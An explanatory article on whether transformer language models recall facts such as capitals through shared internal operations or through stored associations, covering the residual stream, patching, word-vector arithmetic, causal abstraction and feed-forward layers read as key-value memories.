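# Do transformers apply internal functions such as get_capital when they recall facts?

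## The get_capital analogy and the parts of a transformer it concerns

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact that is not in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training. Countries and their capitals are the usual example. Given "The capital of Poland is", a language model will very probably continue with "Warsaw"; with China in place of Poland, it continues with "Beijing". A programmer who wanted this behaviour would write a function, called something like get_capital, that takes a country's name and returns its capital. Nobody wrote such a function into a language model. Training adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicted text well, and whatever produces "Warsaw" is somewhere in those weights. The name get_capital would fit if the same mechanism served Poland, China and every other country, but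 not if the model had learned each capital separately, like entries in a long list.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) introduced the comparison in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, a study of models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. They wrote the process as get_capital(x) = y. The model first brings up the argument x, such as Poland, and a feed-forward layer then turns it into the answer y. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) adopted this idea, calling it an "implicit function", and tried to work out which components supply its argument. Both groups did their closest work on versions of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. Their claim concerns particular parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models.

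### One prompt, one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2). Assume for simplicity that each of the five words in "The capital of Poland is" is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and each layer then revises the five vectors. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-2 Medium, the model that Merullo and colleagues examined most closely, has 24. The running vector at a position, including everything the layers have added so far, is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing itself, and adds its output back. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes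 it.

Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Lv and colleagues, with ℓ for the layer, t for the position and h for the attention head,

$$r^{\ell}_{\text{mid},t} = r^{\ell}_{\text{pre},t} + \sum_{h} a^{\ell,h}_t, \qquad r^{\ell}_{\text{post},t} = r^{\ell}_{\text{mid},t} + m^{\ell}_t .$$

The vectors *a* come from the attention heads and *m* comes from the MLP.

An *attention head* copies information from one token position to another. For each position j up to and including t it computes a weight A, with all the weights summing to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions and multiplies the result by two matrices:

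$$a^{h}_t = W_O^{h} W_V^{h} \sum_{j \le t} A^{h}_{t,j}\, r_{\text{pre},j} .$$

The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrices settle which part of it the head passes on. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and has no access to the others:

$$m_t = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r_{\text{mid},t}) .$$

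Each row of the first matrix belongs to one neuron and responds to a pattern in the incoming vector. The nonlinear function σ damps weak responses, roughly speaking, and each neuron that still responds adds its column of the second matrix. Real models also rescale the vectors before each step, which these equations leave out.

At the last position, "is", the model has to predict the next word. Suppose earlier layers have already brought some information about "capital" there but none about Poland. In a middle layer, one attention head gives most of its weight to the position of "Poland" and adds a transformed copy of that position's vector to the vector at "is", which now carries both the relation and the country. The MLP of the same layer takes this vector as input, some of its neurons respond, and their columns add up to an update that favours "Warsaw". This example is simplified, and a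 real model may well spread the two steps over several layers.

The same layer also updates the vector at "Poland", using the same weights. A position receives no information from positions to its right. In the reworded prompt "Poland's capital is", the word "capital" therefore cannot affect the vector at "Poland", and whatever information the model adds there has to serve any question about Poland. One of the accounts below depends on this constraint.

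After the last layer the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector at "is" into a score (a *logit*) for every token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each score is a sum as well. Writing w for Warsaw's row, r⁰ for the starting vector, and again ignoring the rescaling,

$$\text{logit}(\text{Warsaw}) = w \cdot r^{0} + \sum_{\ell} \Big( \sum_{h} w \cdot a^{\ell,h} + w \cdot m^{\ell} \Big).$$

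A researcher can therefore ask how much each head and each MLP contributed directly to "Warsaw". This makes it possible to propose that a particular MLP applies get_capital. But direct contributions leave out indirect effects. A head that only supplies "Poland" to a later MLP may add nothing to Warsaw's score by itself, yet the model would still fail to answer correctly without it. The question is also largely about MLPs, which have been harder to understand than attention heads. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported "much less success" with MLPs and left them out of most of their analysis.

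### Logit lens, patching, ablation

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that GPT-2's middle layers decode into sensible guesses. For the prompt about Poland, it shows at which layer "Warsaw" first becomes the top-ranked word. The method assumes that intermediate vectors have the format the output step expects, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and for some models they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings for GPT-Neo and for BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model in Merullo's set. Even where the readings look plausible, a word can rank first at layer 10 and vanish later, and information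 the model later uses may never reach the top, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

Newer lenses correct for the change of format. The *Jacobian lens*, from Anthropic's July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, inserts a matrix for each layer that captures the average effect of a vector at that layer on the model's later outputs. In that study, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones.

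*Activation patching* replaces an internal vector from one run with the corresponding vector from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that applies directly to capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of China is" and saves the internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Poland is", replaces one vector, such as the output of a single MLP, with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the scores move from "Warsaw" towards "Beijing". The same test is repeated for the other components. The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can detect. Only the country differs between these two prompts, so a component that processes "capital" does the same thing in both runs and patching will not detect it. Patching does detect that component if "The language of Poland is"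 replaces the China prompt.

Moving a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, and moving it the other way tests whether it is necessary for the answer. A component can pass one test and fail the other. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt can also change the result.

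*Ablation* means setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measuring what the model can no longer do. It is less precise than patching. If a model can't name Poland's capital after an MLP is ablated, the MLP may have been needed to recall capitals, or only to detect that the sentence is in English. If ablation has no effect, that is also weak evidence that the component was unimportant, since other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one case in which they made up about 70% of the missing contribution.

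### Warsaw minus Poland

The idea behind get_capital is older than the transformer. Around 2013 the usual language models gave each word a single fixed vector, whatever the sentence around it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, observed that pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by about the same vector. For capitals this would mean

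$$x_{\text{Warsaw}} - x_{\text{Poland}} \approx x_{\text{Beijing}} - x_{\text{China}} .$$

The word-vector method answers "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to what?" by computing the vector Warsaw − Poland + China and returning the word whose vector is closest to it in direction. The method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", while guessing gets a small fraction of one per cent right.

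Two more papers from the same year included analogies about capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives Paris − France + Italy = Rome. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) report that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word, although the model was not told during training what a capital is. Their analogy test excluded the input words as possible answers, which makes the results look slightly better.

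If the common difference is d, then get_capital(x) = x + d. One limit of such a simple function is that adding a fixed vector never gives two different inputs the same output. Argentina and Mexico both have Spanish as their main language, so a single offset for "language of" could give the exact answer for both only if the two countries had identical vectors. A single offset for opposites would have to be zero. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) note in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* that possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, and only the zero vector equals its own negative. Merullo and colleagues likewise found their mechanism only in relations that pair each subject with its own answer.

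Feucht and colleagues also tested how well the old vector arithmetic works inside a transformer, Llama-2-7b. On the raw internal vectors, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right word 47% of the time. The figure rose to 80% after they multiplied the vectors by the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings, which filters out spelling and other information unrelated to meaning. The test was fairly easy, since the answer only had to beat the other words in the same task, but the results show that something like a capital offset exists in the model's vectors. They don't show whether the model itself adds such an offset when it recalls "Warsaw", because the researchers did the arithmetic. Merullo claims that an MLP does roughly that.

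### Three accounts of the same four facts

The dispute is about how a transformer maps a country to its capital. In mathematics, a function is any rule that assigns one output to each input, so even a printed table of countries and capitals counts as one. By that standard, every model that gets capitals right computes get_capital. Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a talk on the work with Merullo, described two ways the model might carry out the mapping. Either "Warsaw" becomes likely because it goes with the words "Poland", "capital" and "of", or the model infers from an example such as France and Paris that it should apply some abstract f, and applies f to Poland.

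Every account requires some memorisation, because no rule derives "Warsaw" from "Poland" in the way that a rule can turn "silver" into "Silver" and do the same for any other word. The accounts differ over where the model stores this information and how much of the machinery the countries share. The capitals and languages of Poland and China are enough to show these differences.

On the first account, *pairwise storage*, the model holds four separate entries: Poland with capital gives Warsaw, China with capital gives Beijing, Poland with language gives Polish, and China with language gives Chinese. Nothing in the entry for Warsaw helps to produce Beijing. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains an explicit design for an MLP that works this way. Its input is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, and it uses three rows of weights for every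 pairing of a subject with a possible answer, so two countries and four answers need 24 rows. The design recalls every fact correctly, but the number of rows grows with the number of subjects times the number of answers. It proves that an MLP can work as a lookup table, but doesn't show what training produces.

In *enrich then select*, the model retrieves facts earlier. While processing the word "Poland", it adds Warsaw, Polish and much else about the country to the word's vector, and it adds Beijing and Chinese to the vector for "China". The relation then determines which attribute the model extracts: Warsaw or Beijing for "capital", and Polish or Chinese for "language". Geva and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2023. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) condenses it into three steps: early MLPs enrich the subject, the relation reaches the final token, and attention heads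 extract the attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related arrangement in small trained transformers, where each subject's vector is a sum of its attributes and the MLP selects among them.

Only the third account, the *shared operation*, matches the get_capital analogy literally. In this account, one mechanism maps Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing, while another maps the same countries to their languages, Polish and Chinese. The simplest case is word-vector arithmetic, which uses one offset for each relation.

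The second and third accounts are more alike than their names suggest, because selection is also an operation that all countries share and could fairly be called get_capital. They differ in whether Warsaw is already present in Poland's vector when the relation comes into play or is supplied by the relation's mechanism. This distinction is less clear for simple mechanisms, because a matrix that seems to compute Warsaw from Poland's vector may only be selecting information about Warsaw that earlier layers put there. A model could also use more than one method. Merullo and colleagues described Geva's mechanism as different from their own and left it unclear how and when the two interact.

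Even striking experimental results can fit all three accounts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers swapped the vector for France with the one for China inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger and newer model than GPT-2. The same swap changed the answer to China's whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent. Across 192 such trials, which also covered months, animals and number words, the intended answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best. So several relations can use the same representation of a country, as they would use an argument to a function. But a table would give the same result if the country in the query changed, and so would a selector if it received a different country's attributes.

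## What would tell an operation from stored associations

Naming every capital correctly is equally consistent with all three accounts. A new problem can usually show whether someone has learned a procedure or memorized a list. A child who adds 4,817 and 2,396 for the first time isn't reciting a memorized answer. This test doesn't work for capitals, because they are arbitrary. When Brazil moved its capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960, someone who knew everything else about the country could not have worked out the new capital. A model can't work out a capital that was missing from its training data either, whatever its internal mechanism. So neither a wrong answer about an unfamiliar country nor a right answer about a familiar one shows whether the model uses an operation.

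### Canberra and Sydney

A model can also get right answers by a cruder method than any of the three accounts describes. For Poland and France, the capital is also the city that texts mention most often alongside the country. A model that had learned only this association would get both right without using the word "capital". It would fail on Australia (Sydney instead of Canberra), Turkey (Istanbul instead of Ankara) and Brazil (São Paulo or Rio instead of Brasília), so these countries are better test cases than Poland.

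Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how many facts such counting gets right. They took facts from 41 relations and counted how many documents in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, contained both the subject and each possible answer. They then tested four open models trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. A rule that always picks the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. However, the comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because both had to choose from a list of words that are correct answers to some question about the same relation. For capitals, such a list removes most of the wrong answers in advance, so it supplies part of the information that the word "capital" gives in the question.

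In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, it gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744), and Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died. The figure rose from 0% for the most closely linked pairs to 95% for the rarest. Part of that rise is built into the measure, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will appear with it more often. A preference for the more frequent partner can't explain the other 62% of failures.

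Larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also less accurate on rare pairs, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile in place of those models' unknown training data. Fine-tuning (further training on the facts themselves) raised accuracy overall, but the models remained less accurate on rare pairs. This doesn't prove that the models rely on bare association, because two names often appear together in text that states the fact connecting them, so a high count also means more chances to learn the fact itself. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu report that models tend to learn co-occurrence instead of the true association, and that the two kinds of knowledge take different forms inside the model.

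A shared operation might also depend on frequency, since it can only work on a country whose vector the model has learned well. Pavlick describes an experiment in which models are told that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more likely the open Pythia models were to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt. Either a strong stored association or a well-learned country vector would produce that result.

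Answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia takes more than counting how often words appear together, but perhaps not much more. Suppose a model has learned separately that Canberra is Australian and that Canberra is a capital. "Australia" supports Sydney and "capital" supports Wellington, but both support Canberra, so the model picks it. This method would work for nearly every country, even though it includes no stored entry for the capital of Australia and no function that maps a country to its capital.

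A model can also use shortcuts that barely involve the subject. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that much of the research on recall relies on. They judged that the model could have got 510 of these from surface clues, for instance by guessing that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In a separate check, they classed 365 of the 1,209 as too obscure for the model to have memorised. Capitals can offer surface clues too. For example, "Mexico City" contains its country's name.

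To see whether the difference matters inside a model, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text. For the heuristic set, they invented people, so that no model could have memorised facts about them, and kept the answers that a model gave consistently when they reworded the question. They then disrupted the subject's vectors and restored the original values one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token stood out only for exact recall. But a blend of the three kinds of factual prompt, about a third each, showed the same peak as exact recall alone, so the average on its own would suggest a conclusion that about two thirds of the prompts don't support. The two Llama 2 models they tested showed the same pattern.

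MLPs at the last position of the prompt seemed to be decisive for heuristic answers. Merullo and colleagues locate get_capital in the same place, so an MLP that promotes the right answer there may be applying an operation or using a heuristic. The sorting of answers is imperfect because the filters detect only whether a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it, and it covers just seven relations. Still, researchers who run experiments on recall should explain how they excluded guesses.

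### Five tests and what they can separate

Researchers can't tell the accounts apart from a model's answers alone, so they intervene on its mechanism. The table lists the expected result under each account for five kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Pairwise storage | Enrich then select | Shared operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the mechanism found with Poland to China, in an unrelated prompt | Warsaw, or no effect | Beijing, if the mechanism is the selector | Beijing |
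| Replace Poland with China and keep "capital" | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |
| Ablate part of the mechanism | The model loses single facts | It loses one relation (selector) or many facts about one country (enrichment) | It loses one relation for every country |
| Put a new fact into a subject's vector and leave the mechanism alone | The model can't read it | The model reads it | The model reads it if the operation takes the answer from the vector |
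| Make the model work out "Poland" for itself | Warsaw, if the result triggers the stored entry | Failure, unless the model enriches the result too | Warsaw, if the operation comes late enough |

Merullo and colleagues rely most on the test of *reuse*. They took an MLP's output from a prompt about Poland's capital and inserted it while the model was processing "China" among random words, with no hint that capitals were relevant. If this makes "Beijing" a more likely output, it is evidence against pairwise storage, because an entry for Poland has no connection with Beijing. The result would not decide between the other two accounts. A model that enriches its subjects does so whenever it processes "China", even in nonsense, so it may already have retrieved "Beijing", and the inserted vector may only select it.

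The opposite result, "Warsaw", would also be ambiguous, because moving an output fairly tests only an operation that adds the same vector every time. If get_capital multiplies the country's vector by a matrix, its output for Poland points to Warsaw wherever a researcher moves it. A better test of such an operation is to leave the mechanism in place and give it a new argument, or to fit an approximation to some countries and try it on others.

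*Swapping the argument* does not distinguish between the three accounts, as the swap of France for China in Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrated. It does rule out the possibility that the model ignores the subject, for example by completing "was born in" with "London" whoever the sentence is about.

*Ablation* tests which facts a model can no longer recall when a component is disabled. If the model can't name any capital but can still name languages, it has lost something that recall of all the capitals shared. The disabled component could perform the operation, act as the selector, or merely carry the word "capital" to the last position. In the last case, pairwise storage predicts the same loss, because a lookup table also needs the relation as an input. A selective loss therefore helps tell an operation from stored associations only when other evidence shows what the component does.

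*New facts* get round the arbitrariness of capitals. A researcher can invent a country, give it a vector that carries an invented capital, and see whether the unchanged mechanism reads it. A table has no entry to offer. A selector should succeed, and so should a matrix that extracts the capital from the vector. If the operation is the fixed offset get_capital(x) = x + d, there is a further check. Shifting Poland's vector so that the result moves from Warsaw to Kraków also shifts the result for "language" by exactly the same amount:

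$$x' = x + (\text{Kraków} - \text{Warsaw}) \;\Rightarrow\; x' + d_{\text{language}} = (x + d_{\text{language}}) + (\text{Kraków} - \text{Warsaw}).$$

A selector could change the capital and leave the language as it was.

A function in a program works the same way wherever its argument comes from, so one test is whether a model can apply get_capital to a *computed argument*. "The capital of the country that uses the zloty is" calls for this because the prompt never names the country. *Assign and Add* (2026) gives an arithmetic example of passing such a test. A small model learned modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number, with both plain numbers and letters whose values the prompt assigned. Just before the last MLP, its vectors for a sum of letters resembled those for the same sum in numbers, so one circuit appears to handle both.

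Failure on this test is harder to interpret. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so it can't call a function whenever one is needed, as a program can. If the layer with get_capital comes before the one where "Poland" appears, the model will fail even though it has the operation. The enrich-then-select account also predicts failure if early layers do the enriching, because a country that first appears in a middle layer would not be enriched.

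Enrich-then-select and the shared operation are the hardest accounts to tell apart. The most direct experiment would remove whatever encodes Warsaw from Poland's vector, keep the rest, and see whether the model still answers correctly. This requires isolating one attribute inside a vector, which has proved difficult.

### When there is a rule to learn

Some relations, such as addition, do follow a rule, so arguments the model hasn't seen are a proper test of whether it applies an operation. A model that relied only on a memorised list of sums couldn't answer one that wasn't on the list. Llama3-8B, a 2024 model, treats each whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, which gives about half a million additions with answers in that range. A model could in principle memorise many of these, or it could learn something like the column addition taught in schools.

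Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. They used patching to trace how Llama3-8B solves problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs from the middle layers onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce it. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined contributions give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

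They could assign 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model's errors are also evidence of heuristics. The problems it got wrong matched plenty of them, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak, a kind of error that column addition wouldn't produce. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-70B gave similar results.

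Transformers can learn a real procedure, at least on a small scale. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer model that learned modular addition with some modulus p. The model places each number on a circle and adds angles. Its score for a candidate answer c to a + b behaves like

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}\,(a+b-c)\Big),$$

which is largest when c is the right answer. The model gets there by multiplying sines and cosines of the separate angles, using the school formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Neighbouring numbers score almost as high, so it combines several values of k, each with its own circle, and only the right answer does well on all of them. The formula holds for any pair of numbers, whether or not the pair occurred in training.

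Work since 2024 has put larger models somewhere between these two cases. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B, cites evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that mid-sized language models also add by rotation, with numbers arranged on a helix. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models, and concludes that arithmetic in these models is more structured than a bag of heuristics. Some of the disagreement may come from how models split numbers into tokens. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on addition from scratch reliably develop circular representations if they must produce the answer in several tokens. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one appears depends on the details of training. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their result might not apply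 to models that read one digit at a time.

A model could also recall capitals through a collection of heuristics, which is neither a table nor a single function. One neuron could respond to Central European countries and raise Warsaw, Prague and Budapest together, another could respond to countries with Slavic languages, and enough such neurons could single out Warsaw for Poland. Many countries would share these neurons, but no single neuron would be get_capital. Such heuristics could still be reused across contexts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that matter for sums written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems, and found a compact core common to all three formats. If heuristics carry over from one kind of prompt to another, then an operation has to work across the full range of arguments as well as in new contexts.

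### Matching a program to a model

*Causal abstraction* turns the idea of "the model runs this program" into something a researcher can measure. The researcher writes down a program with named variables, here a country, a relation and an answer, and proposes a place inside the model for each variable. Take "The capital of Poland is" as the base prompt and "The language of China is" as the source. Setting the program's country variable to its value from the source gives "Beijing". The researcher then patches the vector (or part of it) that supposedly holds the country and checks whether the model also answers "Beijing". In symbols, for base b, source s and variable X, the match requires

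$$\text{model}\big(b;\ X \leftarrow X(s)\big) = \text{program}\big(b;\ X \leftarrow X(s)\big).$$

The share of prompt pairs for which this holds is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. It is activation patching with a prediction attached.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a puzzle. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a network trained on the task, no group of neurons corresponded to either intermediate result. But once the layer's vector space was rotated, each result had its own direction, and swapping in values from other inputs changed the output as it would in the program. Distributed alignment search finds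 the rotation by trial and adjustment while the network's weights stay fixed.

For capitals, a good match would not distinguish a lookup table from a shared operation. Both take a country and a relation and return an answer, so at this level of detail they are the same program. Enrich-then-select differs because it adds a variable for each attribute of Poland. If the model works this way, swapping only the language variable should change its answer about Poland's language but not its answer about the capital.

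In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried something very close to this on Llama-3.1-8B, with cities in place of countries. They searched for a part of the city's vector that carries its language but not its country, continent or time zone. Swapping that part worked in only 14.3% of new cases. The success rate was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones, but those swaps aren't supposed to change the language, so their success is weak evidence that the part carries it. The result counts against a separate part of the vector for language, or at least one that this search can find. The language could still be in the vector, mixed with other information about the city.

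Li and colleagues also show that average accuracy can be misleading. They trained a small GPT-2 to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a place inside it that appeared to hold the final result, with an accuracy of about 78%. It actually held only C, which alone determined the answer in most of the prompts because "A and B" was false. Similarly, a variable for "the city most often mentioned with this country" would score well as get_capital on any list with many countries like Poland, where that city is the capital, and few like Australia, where it isn't.

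Exceptions are a related problem. If a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and is otherwise right, the program that matches it exactly is get_capital with a special case for Australia. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler program, with "Sydney" counted as an error, may still be the better explanation. That seems reasonable for one country, but a program with a hundred special cases would be a lookup table.

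A more basic objection is that the map used to match a program to a network can do the program's computation itself. Most studies allow only rotations or similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any program that solves the task matches any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer's vector still determines which input produced it, and that every layer has some vector leading to each possible output. Roughly, an unlimited map can then identify the input, compute what the program would do, and choose a vector that makes the network produce the same output.

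Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible enough map, a program for this task matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models' weights were random. Linear maps did not achieve this. Their accuracy rose during training, roughly in step with the model's own ability, which is a reason to prefer them, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Agreement under intervention doesn't by itself establish where the network represents a variable, so *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds conditions, including that each concept have its own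 block of coordinates.

When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed, which suggests that it had memorised the examples. Geiger and colleagues also use generalisation to decide which matches to take seriously. This test can be applied to capitals, even though no model can derive a capital it never came across, because it tests the map rather than the model. A researcher can fit the map on Poland, China and fifty other countries, then try it on Australia, whose capital the model has learned but which was not used to fit the map.

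## Weights and neurons: feed-forward layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for whatever turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each MLP as a memory with thousands of entries. This only takes a rearrangement of the MLP's equation. Write x for the vector that enters the layer, k with index i for row i of the first matrix, and v with index i for column i of the second. Multiplying the first matrix by x gives each neuron a score, σ turns the scores into coefficients, and the second matrix adds up its columns in proportion to them:

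$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

The row is the neuron's *key* and the column is its *value*. An ordinary lookup returns the value of the one key that matches. In an MLP, any number of keys can match to some degree, and the layer returns the weighted sum of their values.

### Three neurons for two countries

A toy layer shows how much the equation leaves unspecified. The vector at the last position is the sum of a country direction and a relation direction, such as Poland + capital. All directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. σ subtracts 1 from each score and replaces negative results with zero. The last three columns of the table give each neuron's coefficient for three inputs.

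| Neuron | Key | Value | France + capital | Poland + capital | Poland + language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France + capital | Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Poland + capital | Warsaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 × capital | *d* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a layer with only neurons 1 and 2, Poland + capital gives neuron 2 a score of 2 and neuron 1 a score of 1, because "capital" matches both keys and "Poland" matches only neuron 2's. Subtracting 1 from each score leaves coefficients of 1 for neuron 2 and 0 for neuron 1, so the layer adds exactly the vector for Warsaw. Without the subtraction, it would also add the vector for Paris, at half the strength of Warsaw's. With this pairwise storage, the layer adds nothing for Poland's language, and the model would need another neuron for that fact.

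Neuron 3 can replace both of them if Warsaw − Poland and Paris − France equal the same offset d, as in word-vector arithmetic. Its key responds to the relation and ignores the country. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Poland becomes Poland + d, which is Warsaw if we ignore the leftover "capital" direction. The same neuron would work for China. A neuron could also have Poland alone as its key and Warsaw, Polish and other attributes together as its value. At the word "Poland", that neuron would perform the enrich step of enrich-then-select.

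Calling an MLP a memory is therefore not evidence that it stores associations rather than applying an operation. The equation holds even for a network with random weights. The evidence has to come from what the keys in trained models respond to and what their values add to the layer's output. A key could respond to a subject paired with a relation, a relation alone, or a subject alone.

### What activates a key

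Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each of its MLPs has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536 keys. They sampled ten keys per layer and, for each one, computed the neuron's coefficient for every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), keeping the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

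The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in layer 1 responds to texts that end in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards most patterns concerned meaning. One key in layer 16, for example, responds to texts about television shows. Consistent with this, a test on 1,600 more keys found that removing the last word of a text changed the coefficients less in the upper layers.

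One layer-10 key responds to statements that someone or something is part of a group, such as a sports team or the Indian delegation. The members and groups vary but the relation stays the same, so this key resembles neuron 3's. But a neuron that recognises a relation may not have a value that helps answer questions about it.

Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each value and compared its top-ranked word with the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. Matches may be rare in the lower layers only because their vectors have a different format, a problem that also affects the logit lens. The clearest matches are stock phrases. The top-ranked word for one layer-15 value is "each", which is also the next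 word in 68% of the 50 texts that most activate its key, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other. Predicting "each" after "resemble" requires a kind of memory, but it is quite different from recalling a capital.

A single neuron also rarely determines what a layer predicts. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output was not the top word of any individual neuron. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". Very frequent patterns may have their own neurons, but most predictions come from the sum of many neurons, so an MLP output that favours "Warsaw" doesn't prove that the layer has a neuron for Warsaw.

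Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at what the values contribute to such a sum. If neuron i has coefficient m, adding its value multiplies the probability of each word w, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, by

$$\exp(m_i \; e_w \cdot v_i),$$

where e is the word's row in the unembedding. Each value thus contains a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the coefficient determines how much the ranking counts for a given text. Annotators read the top 30 words for 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2. They could assign 55% of the words in the first model and 37% in the second to a recognisable concept, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors. One GPT-2 value favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Annotators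 probably missed some concepts, since the task is hard without any context.

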